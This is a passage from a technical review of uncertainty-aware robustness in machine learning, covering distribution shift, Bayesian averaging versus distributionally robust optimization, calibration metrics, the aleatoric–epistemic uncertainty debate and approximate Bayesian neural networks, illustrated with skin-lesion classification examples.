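# Uncertainty-aware robustness: how models represent uncertainty about their data and their parameters, and what it does under distribution shift

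## What a model can be uncertain about, and what shift means

Uncertainty-aware robustness studies how machine-learning models behave on data unlike their training data, and how uncertain their predictions should then be. It draws on Bayesian statistics, which represents uncertainty with probability distributions, and on operations research, where planning for the worst case is common. It usually concerns supervised models, which are functions that take an input x, such as a photograph of a skin lesion, and return a probability for each possible label y, such as malignant or benign.

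### What a single fitted model leaves out

Training sets the numbers inside the function, called parameters or weights (w), using a dataset D of examples, each an input x paired with its correct label y. He, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Deep Learning*, state the standard assumption that the examples are independent draws from one unknown probability distribution p(x, y), called the data distribution. A loss function measures how far a prediction is from the truth, and the best parameters are those with the smallest average loss over that distribution. Nobody can compute this average because p is unknown, so training minimizes the average loss over D instead. Developers then check the result on held-out examples, which were not used in training.

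Training produces one setting of w, and its probabilities leave out many of the ways the model could be wrong. An output of 90% malignant is p(y | x, w), the probability of malignancy assuming that these parameters are right. Another setting that fits D equally well might give 60% for the same photograph, but the fitted model doesn't record that alternative. The held-out check is similarly limited by its data. Held-out examples come from the same distribution as D, so a good result is evidence only about future inputs from that distribution.

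In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) built ten versions of a model that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. The versions differed only in the random starting values of the last stage of training. Their scores varied more on a camera type that was absent from training than on the standard test set, and the smaller number of images from that camera did not easily explain the difference (one-sided p = 0.007). A developer who trained the model only once would have received one of the ten versions by chance, without seeing this variation or knowing which version it was.

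Uncertainty about the parameters w is epistemic, meaning that it comes from lack of knowledge, whereas aleatoric uncertainty would remain even for someone who knew the true data-generating process. He et al. also classify a mismatch between training and test distributions as epistemic, but they concede that the boundary between this mismatch and parameter uncertainty is blurry. If the training set D has few examples near some input, one can describe the problem as poorly determined parameters or as an input from outside the training distribution.

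### How the data can change

Suppose that a classifier learns to tell melanoma from harmless moles at one hospital and then goes into use at another. Distribution shift is any difference between p(x, y) at the old hospital and at the new one. The joint law factors in two ways,

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y),

and each of the textbook kinds of shift changes one factor while its partner stays fixed.

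Under covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y | x) does not. For example, the new hospital's patients may be older and their skin may look different, but a lesion of a given appearance is as likely as before to be malignant. A model that had learned p(y | x) perfectly would need no correction. Real models fit best where training images were plentiful, so a common remedy is importance weighting, which means retraining the model with each old example weighted in proportion to p_new(x)/p_old(x). Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, add that the old data must cover the range of the new, because weighting can't help with a type of lesion that the old hospital never photographed.

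Label shift changes p(y) and leaves p(x | y) alone. Perhaps melanoma made up 10% of lesions at the old hospital, a referral centre, and makes up 2% at the new one, while melanomas themselves look the same. Bayes' rule then gives the correction:

p_new(y | x) ∝ p_old(y | x) × p_new(y)/p_old(y).

If the correct probability of melanoma for a photograph was 50% at the old hospital, it is about 16% at the new one, even though the photograph and the disease have not changed. An uncorrected model would greatly overestimate the probability of cancer.

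In concept shift, the relation p(y | x) changes while p(x) stays the same. Specialists at the new hospital might call some borderline lesions malignant that specialists elsewhere call benign, so the same photograph would get a different label. Castro and colleagues see no clear remedy without relabelling some of the data or making assumptions about how the practice changed.

Real evidence is seldom so easy to classify. Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, tested a skin-condition model on new cases from clinics in the San Francisco Bay Area. They measured top-3 accuracy, the share of cases in which the reference diagnosis is among the model's three most probable. It was 82.6% on held-out cases from the model's own sources, 73.6% on the clinics' photographs and 70.7% on photographs that patients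 took themselves. Infections were more common in the new data. When the researchers resampled the new cases to match the old mix of conditions, accuracy rose to 83.6% on the clinics' photographs and 79.1% on the patients', which suggests that the gap is mostly label shift. But when they resampled the old held-out cases to match the new mix, accuracy fell only to 78.9%. The mix of conditions matters, but how much of the gap it explains depends on which dataset is resampled.

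The list of possible labels can also change. In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) froze the internal features of a network trained on skin cancers and fitted a simple classifier on top. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies within each class, was 0.62 on cancer images but 0.21 on a collection dominated by eczema, infections and other non-cancerous conditions, where guessing among the seven categories would give 0.14. The simple classifier had seen labelled examples of the new categories, so missing labels cannot fully explain the drop; the frozen features barely separated those conditions. For the same network, the gap between skin tones was 0.14 on a different dataset that held the diagnoses broadly fixed, though the groups compared were small.

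*A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) describes joint shifts, in which several factors change together, as the usual case in healthcare. In its melanoma example, doctors mark suspicious-looking lesions with ink, and a classifier can learn to associate ink with cancer. At a hospital with different marking habits, the photographs look different, which changes p(x), and ink no longer carries the same information, which changes p(y | x). Statistics alone may not reveal what caused a shift. In a hypothetical case from the paper, a sepsis model fails at a second hospital. Analysts notice that the inputs differ and apply importance weights, but this has little effect because the real cause is monitoring equipment that gives different readings for the same patient.

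### Averaging and worst cases

The Bayesian way to represent doubt about parameters is to keep many settings of w in play. A prior p(w) is a probability distribution over the parameters before anyone looks at the data. Bayes' rule turns it into a posterior, p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) p(w), which gives more weight to settings that make the observed labels probable. A prediction then averages over the posterior:

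p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw.

This is the posterior predictive, or Bayesian model average. If two parameter settings with equal posterior weight give a photograph probabilities of 90% and 60% for the same label, the average is 75%. Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a large network, and much research goes into approximating it.

Doubt about the data distribution calls for something else, since D contains no examples from the new hospital. Castro and colleagues observe that if one assumes nothing about how the data may change, performance after the change can be arbitrarily poor. So one has to draw a boundary. An ambiguity set 𝒬 is a collection of data distributions against which the model is meant to be safe: for instance, every patient population in which the old hospital's melanomas and moles look the same but melanoma makes up between 1% and 15% of lesions. Distributionally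 robust optimization (DRO) then picks the parameters whose worst expected loss over the set is smallest:

min over w of max over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[loss(w; x, y)].

Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe the ambiguity set as the family of distributions consistent with any available structural or statistical information.

Averaging and worst-case reasoning are different ways of handling uncertainty, and they can recommend opposite actions on the same facts. Suppose one account of a lesion puts the probability of melanoma at 1% and another puts it at 30%, and given the evidence, the first is nine times as likely to be right. Suppose also that missing a melanoma is 20 times as harmful as an unneeded biopsy, which counts as 1 unit of harm. A doctor who averages the two accounts gets a probability of 3.9%. The expected harm is then 0.78 for leaving the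 lesion alone and 0.96 for a biopsy, so this doctor leaves it alone. A doctor who guards against the worst case compares the highest expected harm under either account, which is 6 for leaving the lesion alone and 0.99 for a biopsy, and orders the biopsy.

Averaging requires weights, which may be wrong. Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimisation with Bayesian Ambiguity Sets*, warn that minimizing expected risk under posterior beliefs can lead to poor decisions when the model is wrong or the observations are few and noisy. The worst-case rule requires only a boundary for the set of distributions, but it ignores how plausible each one is, so a single implausible distribution in the set can determine the answer. Kuhn and colleagues support the rule with findings from psychology and neuroscience that many decision-makers have little tolerance for ambiguity,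 though these findings describe what people prefer and don't show that the preference is wise.

The two kinds of uncertainty also respond differently to more data. In *Posterior and Likelihood Sensitivity in Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026) separately measure how much the expected cost changes under perturbations of the posterior and of the likelihood, the model's assumed distribution of the data given the parameters. Sensitivity to the posterior vanishes once learning has removed the uncertainty about the parameters. A million more photographs from the old hospital would reduce that uncertainty, but would not show whether the new hospital resembles the old one.

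### Two meanings of robustness

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early survey of the field's practical research questions, sets two requirements for a model under shift. The model should often perform well on the new distribution, and when it performs badly, there should be some internal sign of this so that the system can act cautiously or call on a human. The paper's example of failing both requirements is a speech recognizer trained on clean recordings, which does very poorly on noisy speech and is often highly confident in its errors.

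Staying accurate under shift and signalling when predictions may be wrong are separate requirements. If a lesion classifier's accuracy drops from 95% to 60% and its average confidence also drops to 60%, it has not stayed accurate, but it is still usable because a clinic can send the doubtful cases to a dermatologist. A classifier whose accuracy drops only to 90% while its confidence stays at 99% has kept most of its accuracy but gives almost no warning of its errors. Roughly speaking, worst-case training aims to preserve accuracy and averaging over parameters aims to provide the warning, though each can help with both. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) want a model's confidence to fall with its accuracy as inputs move away from the training data. If an input's true label is not among the model's options, the probabilities should be spread widely.

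### Calibration and scoring rules

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the predictions it makes at 80% confidence are correct. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues point out in *Classifier Calibration* (2021) that this common definition covers only the most probable label. A stricter definition requires the whole list of probabilities to match the observed frequencies. With more than two labels, a model can meet the common definition without meeting the stricter one.

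Expected calibration error (ECE) puts a number on the mismatch. One sorts N predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|.

Suppose a model classifies ten lesions as malignant or benign, each with 90% confidence, and six of the ten answers are correct. All ten fall in one bin, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is |0.6 − 0.9| = 0.3.

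The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counting 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Here it is (6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²)/10 = 0.33, and lower is better. The log-likelihood is the average logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the true label. Here it is (6 ln 0.9 + 4 ln 0.1)/10 = −0.98, and higher is better. If the model's confidence had been 60% each time, the ECE would be 0, the Brier score 0.24 and the log-likelihood −0.67. Silva Filho and colleagues sum the squared errors over all the labels, which doubles the Brier score in a two-label problem, while Ovadia and colleagues divide that sum by the number of labels.

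| Ten predictions, six correct | ECE | Brier score | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence 90% | 0.30 | 0.33 | −0.98 |
| Stated confidence 60% | 0.00 | 0.24 | −0.67 |

ECE has a loophole, which Ovadia and colleagues describe: a model that returns the overall frequency of each label for every input is perfectly calibrated and tells nobody anything. The Brier score and the log-likelihood close it because they are strictly proper scoring rules, meaning that the true probabilities, and only those, give the best expected score. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. If an event has probability p and the forecast is s, the expected score is

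p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s² = p(1 − p) + (s − p)².

Reporting s instead of p adds a penalty of (s − p)². In the example above, that penalty is 0.3² = 0.09, the difference between 0.33 and 0.24.

As an example of this loophole, suppose that 20% of the lesions at a clinic are malignant. A model that outputs 20% for every lesion has an ECE of 0, but its Brier score is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for predicting when language models succeed, gives the general formula q(1 − q) for a forecaster who always reports the base rate q. Suppose that another model separates the lesions into two equal groups, one with 40% malignant and one with none, and outputs those percentages. Its ECE is also 0, but its Brier score is 0.12. The base-rate model scores 0.04 worse because it gives the same probability to both groups.

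Proper scores still need careful interpretation. For a rare disease, always forecasting the base rate q gives a low Brier score (about 0.01 when q is 1%), so a model's Brier score means little unless it is compared with that baseline. The log-likelihood penalizes confident mistakes without limit, so assigning a probability of zero to a single true label makes the average minus infinity.

All these measures depend on the data distribution as well as on the model. When a calibrated model assigns 80% confidence to its predictions, 80% of them are correct on inputs from a particular distribution. If that distribution changes, the model can lose its calibration without any change to its parameters. In the retinal study by D'Amour and colleagues, two of the ten models had nearly identical calibration curves on each of the four camera types in the training data, but markedly different curves on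 a fifth type that was not in the training data.

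## Separating noise in the data from the model's lack of knowledge

A classifier can give a lesion a 50% chance of being malignant for very different reasons. The uncertainty is mostly aleatoric if the training data held thousands of lesions that looked like this one and half of them were malignant, and epistemic if the data held nothing similar. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". Someone who speaks no Swahili may give each answer 50% in both cases, but a dictionary can remove only their uncertainty about the word.

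A doctor who must choose immediately between ordering a biopsy and discharging a patient may need only the model's predicted probability of 50%. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that the reason for that prediction matters when the doctor can postpone the decision or gather information first.

### The entropy decomposition

The usual way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty relies on entropy, which measures how spread out a probability distribution over labels is:

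H[p] = −Σ_y p(y) log₂ p(y).

Entropy is 0 bits when one label has probability 1, and 1 bit when two labels have probability ½ each. The prediction under one parameter setting w is p_w(y), and its average over the posterior is the posterior predictive, p̄(y). The total uncertainty about the label is the entropy of this average, H[p̄].

If someone revealed the correct w, the remaining uncertainty would be H[p_w]. Nobody knows w, so the standard measure of aleatoric uncertainty averages this quantity over the posterior, giving E_w H[p_w]. The measure of epistemic uncertainty is the average distance of the individual predictions from p̄, where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

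E_w KL(p_w ‖ p̄) = E_w Σ_y p_w(y) log₂[p_w(y)/p̄(y)].

Splitting the logarithm gives two terms. The part with log p_w(y) is −E_w H[p_w]. In the part with log p̄(y), only the factor p_w(y) depends on w, and its average is p̄(y), so this part equals −Σ_y p̄(y) log₂ p̄(y), or H[p̄]. Rearranging,

H[p̄] = E_w H[p_w] + E_w KL(p_w ‖ p̄),

or total = aleatoric + epistemic. The last term is the mutual information between the label and the parameters, the average number of bits by which learning w would reduce the uncertainty about the label. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, report a broad consensus behind these measures, which they then criticize. In practice researchers can't compute the averages exactly and use a sample of parameter settings, often only five to ten trained networks.

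Suppose the posterior gives equal weight to two hypotheses about a lesion. If both put the probability of malignancy at 0.5, learning which is right would not change the prediction, so all of its 1 bit of entropy is aleatoric. If one puts the probability at 0.99 and the other at 0.01, the average is still 0.5 and the total entropy is still 1 bit. But learning which hypothesis is right would leave only 0.08 bit, so 0.08 bit is aleatoric and 0.92 bit is epistemic.

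These two cases give the same prediction for one lesion but different predictions for a pair. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) uses such joint predictions to distinguish ambiguity from insufficient data. If both hypotheses predict 0.5, two lesions that the model can't distinguish have the same diagnosis half the time. If the hypotheses predict 0.99 and 0.01, the diagnoses agree 98% of the time, because under either hypothesis nearly all such lesions have the same diagnosis. In the second case, a single biopsy would cut the uncertainty about the next lesion from 1 bit to 0.14 bit.

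### What counts as reducible

Textbooks often define aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible and epistemic uncertainty as reducible. Hüllermeier and Waegeman adopt this criterion but ask what "reducible" means. If the inputs and the type of model stay the same, more examples help to locate the best parameters. A developer can also change the inputs. Two kinds of lesion that overlap in photographs might be distinguishable under a microscope, so adding the microscope image could remove uncertainty that had seemed irreducible. According to *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2024), the extra feature lowers aleatoric uncertainty but raises epistemic uncertainty, because it spreads the same examples over a larger space with more empty regions.

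A die roll raises the same problem. It is deterministic given enough microscopic information, so it is random only relative to models that leave that information out. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) gives this example but makes an exception for fundamental physics, where some randomness is part of the theory itself.

Researchers also disagree about how to classify errors caused by the choice of model. A straight line fitted to a curved relationship will make errors even with infinite data. In *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (ICLR Blogposts), Kirchhof and colleagues explain that some researchers call these errors aleatoric, because no amount of data will remove them from a linear model, while others call them epistemic, because a better model would remove them.

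Much practical work defines epistemic uncertainty more narrowly, as whatever uncertainty more training data would remove. A much-cited 2017 paper by Kendall and Gal calls it "uncertainty which can be explained away given enough data". Young (2026), who quotes this phrase in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that the definition is inconsistent with using mutual information to measure epistemic uncertainty.

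### When more training data does not help

The proof uses an example with only two inputs, X = 0 and X = 1. A fair coin flip sets a hidden bit J to 0 or 1. Every training input is at X = 0, where the labels are fair coin flips unrelated to J. The label at X = 1 always equals J, and the task is to predict it. In the melanoma setting, X = 1 could be a type of lesion that the old hospital never photographed, and J could be whether that type is malignant.

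The training data have the same distribution whether J is 0 or 1, so they carry no information about J. The posterior probability that J = 1 stays at ½ however many examples there are. The total uncertainty about the label at X = 1 is log 2, or 1 bit. J determines this label, so the expected entropy given J is 0 and the entire bit is mutual information. A single label from X = 1 reveals J and brings the mutual information to 0.

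This uncertainty is entirely epistemic by the entropy measure, with an aleatoric term of 0. But more training data removes none of it, so under the narrow definition it would have to be aleatoric.

The example is extreme because no training input falls at X = 1, but allowing a small fraction to fall there changes little at realistic sample sizes. Suppose labels at X = 1 match J 90% of the time and one training input in 10,000 falls there. Young's bounds imply that after 7,800 examples, at least a quarter of the original mutual information remains on average. Ten labels requested directly at X = 1 would reduce it to below 0.01 bit.

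New data can even increase the epistemic term. Suppose J and the label are independent fair bits, and a sensor reports only whether they match. Knowing J doesn't help predict the label before the reading, but determines it afterwards. The total uncertainty stays at 1 bit, but the reading moves all of it from aleatoric to epistemic. In a simulated regression problem whose training data carried no information about the hidden variable, Young found that the epistemic term rose by about a quarter, from a very small base, as the training set grew from 2 to 32 examples.

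To remove the inconsistency, Young specifies where new data would come from, which gives three kinds of uncertainty:

- **Aleatoric uncertainty** remains even for someone who knows the hidden variable.
- **Sample-reducible epistemic uncertainty** disappears with unlimited further examples from the training distribution.
- **Mechanism-reducible epistemic uncertainty** survives those examples but disappears with data collected in another way, such as a label from X = 1.

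A developer can reduce sample-reducible uncertainty by collecting more of the same kind of data, such as more photographs from the same hospital. Mechanism-reducible uncertainty requires different data, such as photographs of the missing lesion type from elsewhere. The developer cannot tell from a single epistemic score which kind of data to collect.

Young accepts that few researchers take the narrow definition literally, and that most would say only that some data could in principle reduce epistemic uncertainty. But Young argues that common practice still relies on the narrow definition. Researchers validate estimators by showing that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as the dataset grows, and at least one popular estimator has this shrinkage built into its formula. Some systems also respond to high epistemic uncertainty by sampling more data from the same distribution.

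That last criticism applies less to active learning, in which an algorithm chooses which inputs people label. A common rule picks the input whose label has the highest mutual information with the parameters. In Young's example, this rule would immediately pick X = 1, because labels at X = 0 score zero. The rule fails only if the candidate pool has no input at X = 1.

The calculation also assumes that the modeller considered both values of J. If all the hypotheses in a model agree at X = 1, the mutual information there is zero, however wrong they are. Young proves that disagreement between trained networks, which is often used in place of the exact calculation, can also vanish while the true epistemic term stays positive.

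Standard checks may not reveal the problem. Young says that a predictor that outputs 50% at X = 1 passes every calibration test. This is true on average over both values of J, and on held-out data from X = 0. For any particular value of J, a few labels from X = 1 would show that 50% is badly calibrated, but the developer doesn't have those labels.

### Uncertainty about the domain

In Young's example, an input at X = 1 is also unlike anything in the training data. Aldoma, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough*, treat doubt about whether an input belongs to the model's domain as a third source of uncertainty, beside aleatoric and epistemic. A lesion classifier that receives a photograph of a shoe must still divide its probability between malignant and benign. Aldoma and colleagues would therefore also model how probable the input itself is, p(x | D),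 and combine the two:

p(x, y | D) = p(x | D) p(y | x, D).

The photograph of the shoe should then have a very low p(x | D), whatever the classifier outputs.

Aldoma and colleagues' claim that this joint distribution captures all the sources of uncertainty seems too strong. A low p(x | D) shows that an input is unusual but not whether more data would improve the prediction. If labels at X = 1 were fair coin flips regardless of J, that region would be just as unfamiliar, but learning J would not help. The joint distribution also misses concept shift, where familiar-looking lesions get different labels. The photographs are as probable as before, and p(y | x, D) still reflects the old labels, so neither factor reveals the shift.

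*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) proposes a different third category, ontological uncertainty, or doubt about whether the variables, categories and type of model are adequate. For example, if a classifier's only labels are melanoma and mole, neither is right for a photograph of eczema, even though the image may look like ordinary skin.

### Whether the entropy measures capture ignorance

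Wimmer and colleagues question the entropy measures even when the problem and the source of data stay the same. They list properties that a measure of epistemic uncertainty should have and show that mutual information lacks several. The table gives the measures for six beliefs about the probability that a lesion is malignant. The last column shows the variance of that probability, an alternative epistemic measure.

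| Belief about the probability | Total entropy (bits) | Expected entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| 0.01 or 0.99, equally likely | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.240 |
| 0 or 1, equally likely | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.250 |
| Anywhere from 0 to 1, uniformly | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.083 |
| Anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, uniformly | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.013 |
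| Anywhere from 0.6 to 1, uniformly | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.013 |

A uniform belief from 0 to 1 commonly represents complete ignorance, so Wimmer and colleagues expect it to have the highest epistemic uncertainty, but its mutual information is only 0.28 bit. Mutual information reaches its maximum of 1 bit for a belief in which only 0 and 1 remain possible, which they regard as considerable knowledge. They also expect epistemic uncertainty to stay the same when a belief shifts without changing its spread, but the beliefs in the last two rows have equal widths and different mutual information.

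Mutual information is easier to defend as a measure of how much a label would reveal. If the probability is either 0 or 1, one biopsy settles the diagnosis of every similar lesion. Under the uniform belief, one biopsy lowers uncertainty about the next lesion only from 1 bit to 0.92 bit. Wimmer and colleagues accept that the mathematics is correct and conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses better than it measures ignorance.

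They also doubt that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty should add up to the total. They argue that total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum when learning starts. If the measures share a scale, subtracting epistemic from total uncertainty then leaves zero aleatoric uncertainty, even when the labels are noisy. The difference could be at best a lower bound on the true noise.

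In practice, the aleatoric estimate also changes with epistemic uncertainty. Wimmer and colleagues trained image classifiers on 1% to 100% of two standard datasets. In three of four cases, the estimated aleatoric uncertainty started high and fell as the training set grew, although the noise in the data had not changed. The ICLR Blogposts article reports that Mucsányi and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999 between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates of twelve methods.

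### Starting from a decision

Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, attribute much of the confusion to using two words for too many quantities. Researchers have used "aleatoric" for four quantities that can all differ: the spread of labels in the training data, the spread in the evaluation data, the expected entropy E_w H[p_w], and the entropy a prediction would have given infinite data.

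Their alternative starts from a decision and its loss function, and defines uncertainty as the loss a person expects, given their own beliefs, from the best available action. This is the variance when the person must report a single number and the loss is squared error, and the entropy when they report a probability distribution and the loss is the negative log-likelihood.

Other decisions give other measures of uncertainty. In the earlier biopsy example, a missed melanoma has a harm of 20 and an unneeded biopsy has a harm of 1. If the probability of melanoma is p, the expected harm of the better action is the smaller of 20p and 1 − p. This is largest at p = 1/21, or about 5%, where both actions have an expected harm of about 0.95. At 50%, a biopsy is the better action and its expected harm is only 0.5. Entropy is higher for the 50% lesion, but the doctor's expected harm is higher for the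 5% lesion.

Bickford Smith and colleagues define reducible uncertainty as the present uncertainty minus the uncertainty expected after collecting unlimited data under a stated policy. In Young's example, the reducible part is 0 if the policy samples only X = 0, and 1 bit if it can also sample X = 1. This definition already made reducibility depend on the source of the data before Young's paper, which adds a proof that the usual measure and definition conflict.

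*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* also treats the entropy terms as estimates that can be far off when data are scarce. Under the uniform belief in the table, the expected entropy is 0.72 bit. This is an average over the malignancy rates the model considers possible, and it doesn't measure the noise in the real data. After unlimited data, the remaining entropy could be anything from 0, if such lesions are always malignant or always benign, to 1 bit, if half are malignant.

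### Deriving the measures from one risk

If each loss function brings its own measure, the competing formulas may have a common origin. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, derive many of them from a single average. One draws parameters w from the posterior, draws a label ŷ from the model's prediction, and then scores the true distribution against that label. Suppose that ŷ is 1 for malignant and 0 for benign, and write p, p_w and p̄ for the true, predicted and average predicted probabilities of malignancy. With squared loss the average is

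E_w E_ŷ[(p − ŷ)²] = (p̄ − p)² + E_w[(p_w − p̄)²] + E_w[p_w(1 − p_w)].

The terms on the right are a bias, a variance that serves as the epistemic measure, and an aleatoric term. If the two hypotheses predict 0.99 and 0.01 and the truth is 0.99, these terms are about 0.24, 0.24 and 0.01, respectively. With logarithmic loss, they become KL(p̄ ‖ p), the mutual information and the expected entropy. The standard split is therefore this average loss without its bias term. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules*, had also built measures from scoring rules, choosing the rule to suit the prediction task. All three also co-wrote the critique by Wimmer and colleagues.

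On this account, Wimmer and colleagues' requirements are constraints on the loss. Logarithmic loss treats a gap in probability as larger near 0 or 1 than near 0.5, so a belief that moves towards 1 gains mutual information. Under squared loss, the variance stays at 0.013 in the last two rows of the table. But squared loss doesn't meet the objection about ignorance either, because the variance is 0.250 for the belief in 0 or 1 and only 0.083 for the uniform belief. Alamri and colleagues accept that ranking, because in their framework epistemic uncertainty is the distance of the hypotheses from their average. Measuring how little the model knows would still require a different measure.

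Researchers also disagree about whether a model's bias is part of its epistemic uncertainty. Jimenez, Juergens and Waegeman, in *Position: Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Methods Are Fundamentally Incomplete*, say it is, and so regard existing estimates as incomplete. Alamri and colleagues treat bias as a comparison with reality that lies outside the model's uncertainty. Under either classification, a user who doesn't know p can't see the bias. For example, if every hypothesis gives a malignant lesion a 1% chance of malignancy, the variance and the mutual information are both zero.

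Sale and colleagues (2026), whose paper Alamri and colleagues discuss, defend the aleatoric–epistemic distinction as meaningful and attribute its problems to the current mathematics. They also stress that the distinction is relative to a model, which Alamri and colleagues illustrate with a group of trained models. For example, a clinic might have two models that predict 0.99 and 0.01 for the same lesion. If it plans to choose one at random, the 0.92 bit of disagreement is epistemic uncertainty about which model it will use. If it plans to average them, it has one model that predicts 0.5, and the same 0.92 bit becomes part of that model's aleatoric uncertainty. The average loss is identical under both plans.

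The distinction can still be useful even though it is relative. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, writing about engineering in 2009, argued that it tells others which uncertainties a modeller intends to reduce. A clinic that has chosen its camera, its model and its possible sources of new labels can ask how much of its uncertainty those labels would remove. If it later buys a microscope, it will have to divide the uncertainty again.

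## A probability distribution over the model's parameters

The entropy measures all require a posterior distribution over the parameters, p(w | D). For linear regression with Gaussian noise, a few lines of algebra give this posterior exactly. The resulting uncertainty also grows as inputs move away from the training data, a property people want from neural networks.

### Linear regression, where the posterior is exact

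Suppose that a clinic predicts how deep a lesion goes from its width, both on standardized scales where 0 is the average. The model is y = wᵀx + ε, where x is the pair (1, width), w holds an intercept and a slope, and ε is Gaussian noise with variance σ². If the prior on w is Gaussian with mean 0 and covariance Σ₀, the posterior is also Gaussian, with covariance Σ and mean μ:

Σ⁻¹ = Σ₀⁻¹ + XᵀX/σ² and μ = ΣXᵀY/σ².

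The rows of X are the training inputs, and Y lists their labels. Each example adds to Σ⁻¹, which makes Σ smaller. For a new input x, the predicted mean is μᵀx and the predictive variance is

σ² + xᵀΣx,

the noise plus the variance that comes from not knowing w.

Suppose σ² is 1, both weights have prior variance 1, and the training set has ten lesions, five of width −1 and five of width +1. Then XᵀX has 10s on its diagonal and 0s elsewhere, so Σ⁻¹ has 11s on its diagonal, and xᵀΣx = (1 + width²)/11. With a hundred lesions divided the same way, the denominator becomes 101.

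| Width of new lesion | Noise | xᵀΣx, 10 examples | xᵀΣx, 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 9.18 | 1.00 |

The variance grows with distance because the width multiplies any error in the slope. More examples shrink the variance everywhere, even at width 10, where there are no data. This reduction is correct only if the relation stays straight that far, and the formula doesn't account for the possibility that it bends.

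Now add a third feature, the amount of surgical ink in the photograph, and suppose that no training photograph has any. The data then contain no information about the ink weight, so it keeps its prior, N(0, 1). If a new photograph has an ink value of 3, the predicted mean does not change, because the ink weight has mean zero, but the variance rises by 3² × 1 = 9. The much wider error bar seems a sensible response to a feature that was absent from the training data.

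### Why a network's posterior has no formula

Written in full, Bayes' rule divides by a normalizing constant called the evidence:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D), where p(D) = ∫ p(D | w) p(w) dw.

In linear regression, the logarithm of p(D | w) p(w) is quadratic in w, so the integral has a known solution. A neural network passes its weighted sums through non-linear functions and then multiplies the results by further weights. *A Study of Bayesian Neural Network Surrogates for Bayesian Optimization* (2023) gives this non-linearity in the parameters as the reason exact inference is intractable. Brute force is also impractical, because trying ten values for each of just 20 weights would take 10²⁰ evaluations, and modern networks have millions of weights or more.

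*Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021), a short introduction, describes two ways around the integral. Markov chain Monte Carlo draws a sequence of parameter settings that eventually follow the posterior. It needs only a function proportional to the posterior, so p(D) drops out. Variational inference picks a simple family of distributions and optimizes to find a member close to the posterior. With either approach, prediction works the same way: one draws S settings and averages their predictions,

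p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/S) Σ_s p(y | x, w_s).

### Approximations built around one trained network

The energy U(w) = −log p(D | w) − log p(w) is low where the posterior density is high. Ordinary regularized training searches for the minimum of U, the MAP solution.

The Laplace approximation puts a Gaussian at that minimum and takes its covariance from the curvature of U there. If U has curvature 100 along some weight, the Gaussian's variance along it is 1/100. For linear regression, this gives the exact posterior because U is quadratic. For a network, it keeps the trained solution and the posterior's shape nearby, but loses everything further away, including other good solutions.

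The full covariance matrix is also enormous. For a ResNet-18, a common image network with 11.2 million parameters, it would have about 125 trillion entries. *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (Sørensen, Richter and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the last-layer version on networks that score rodents' sleep recordings. This version fixes all the earlier layers at their MAP values and applies the Gaussian only to the final layer. It takes little computation and can be added to a trained network, but it treats the features computed by the earlier layers as certain. If those layers give an unfamiliar lesion the same features as a common mole, the last-layer posterior cannot distinguish the two.

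Drawing weights from a Laplace Gaussian can also work badly in practice. In *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (2024), this method was significantly worse at detecting out-of-distribution images than a variant that generates its samples with a diffusion process.

Mean-field variational inference gives every weight its own mean and variance and assumes that the weights are independent. Training adjusts these numbers to minimize

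−E_q[log p(D | w)] + KL(q ‖ p(w)),

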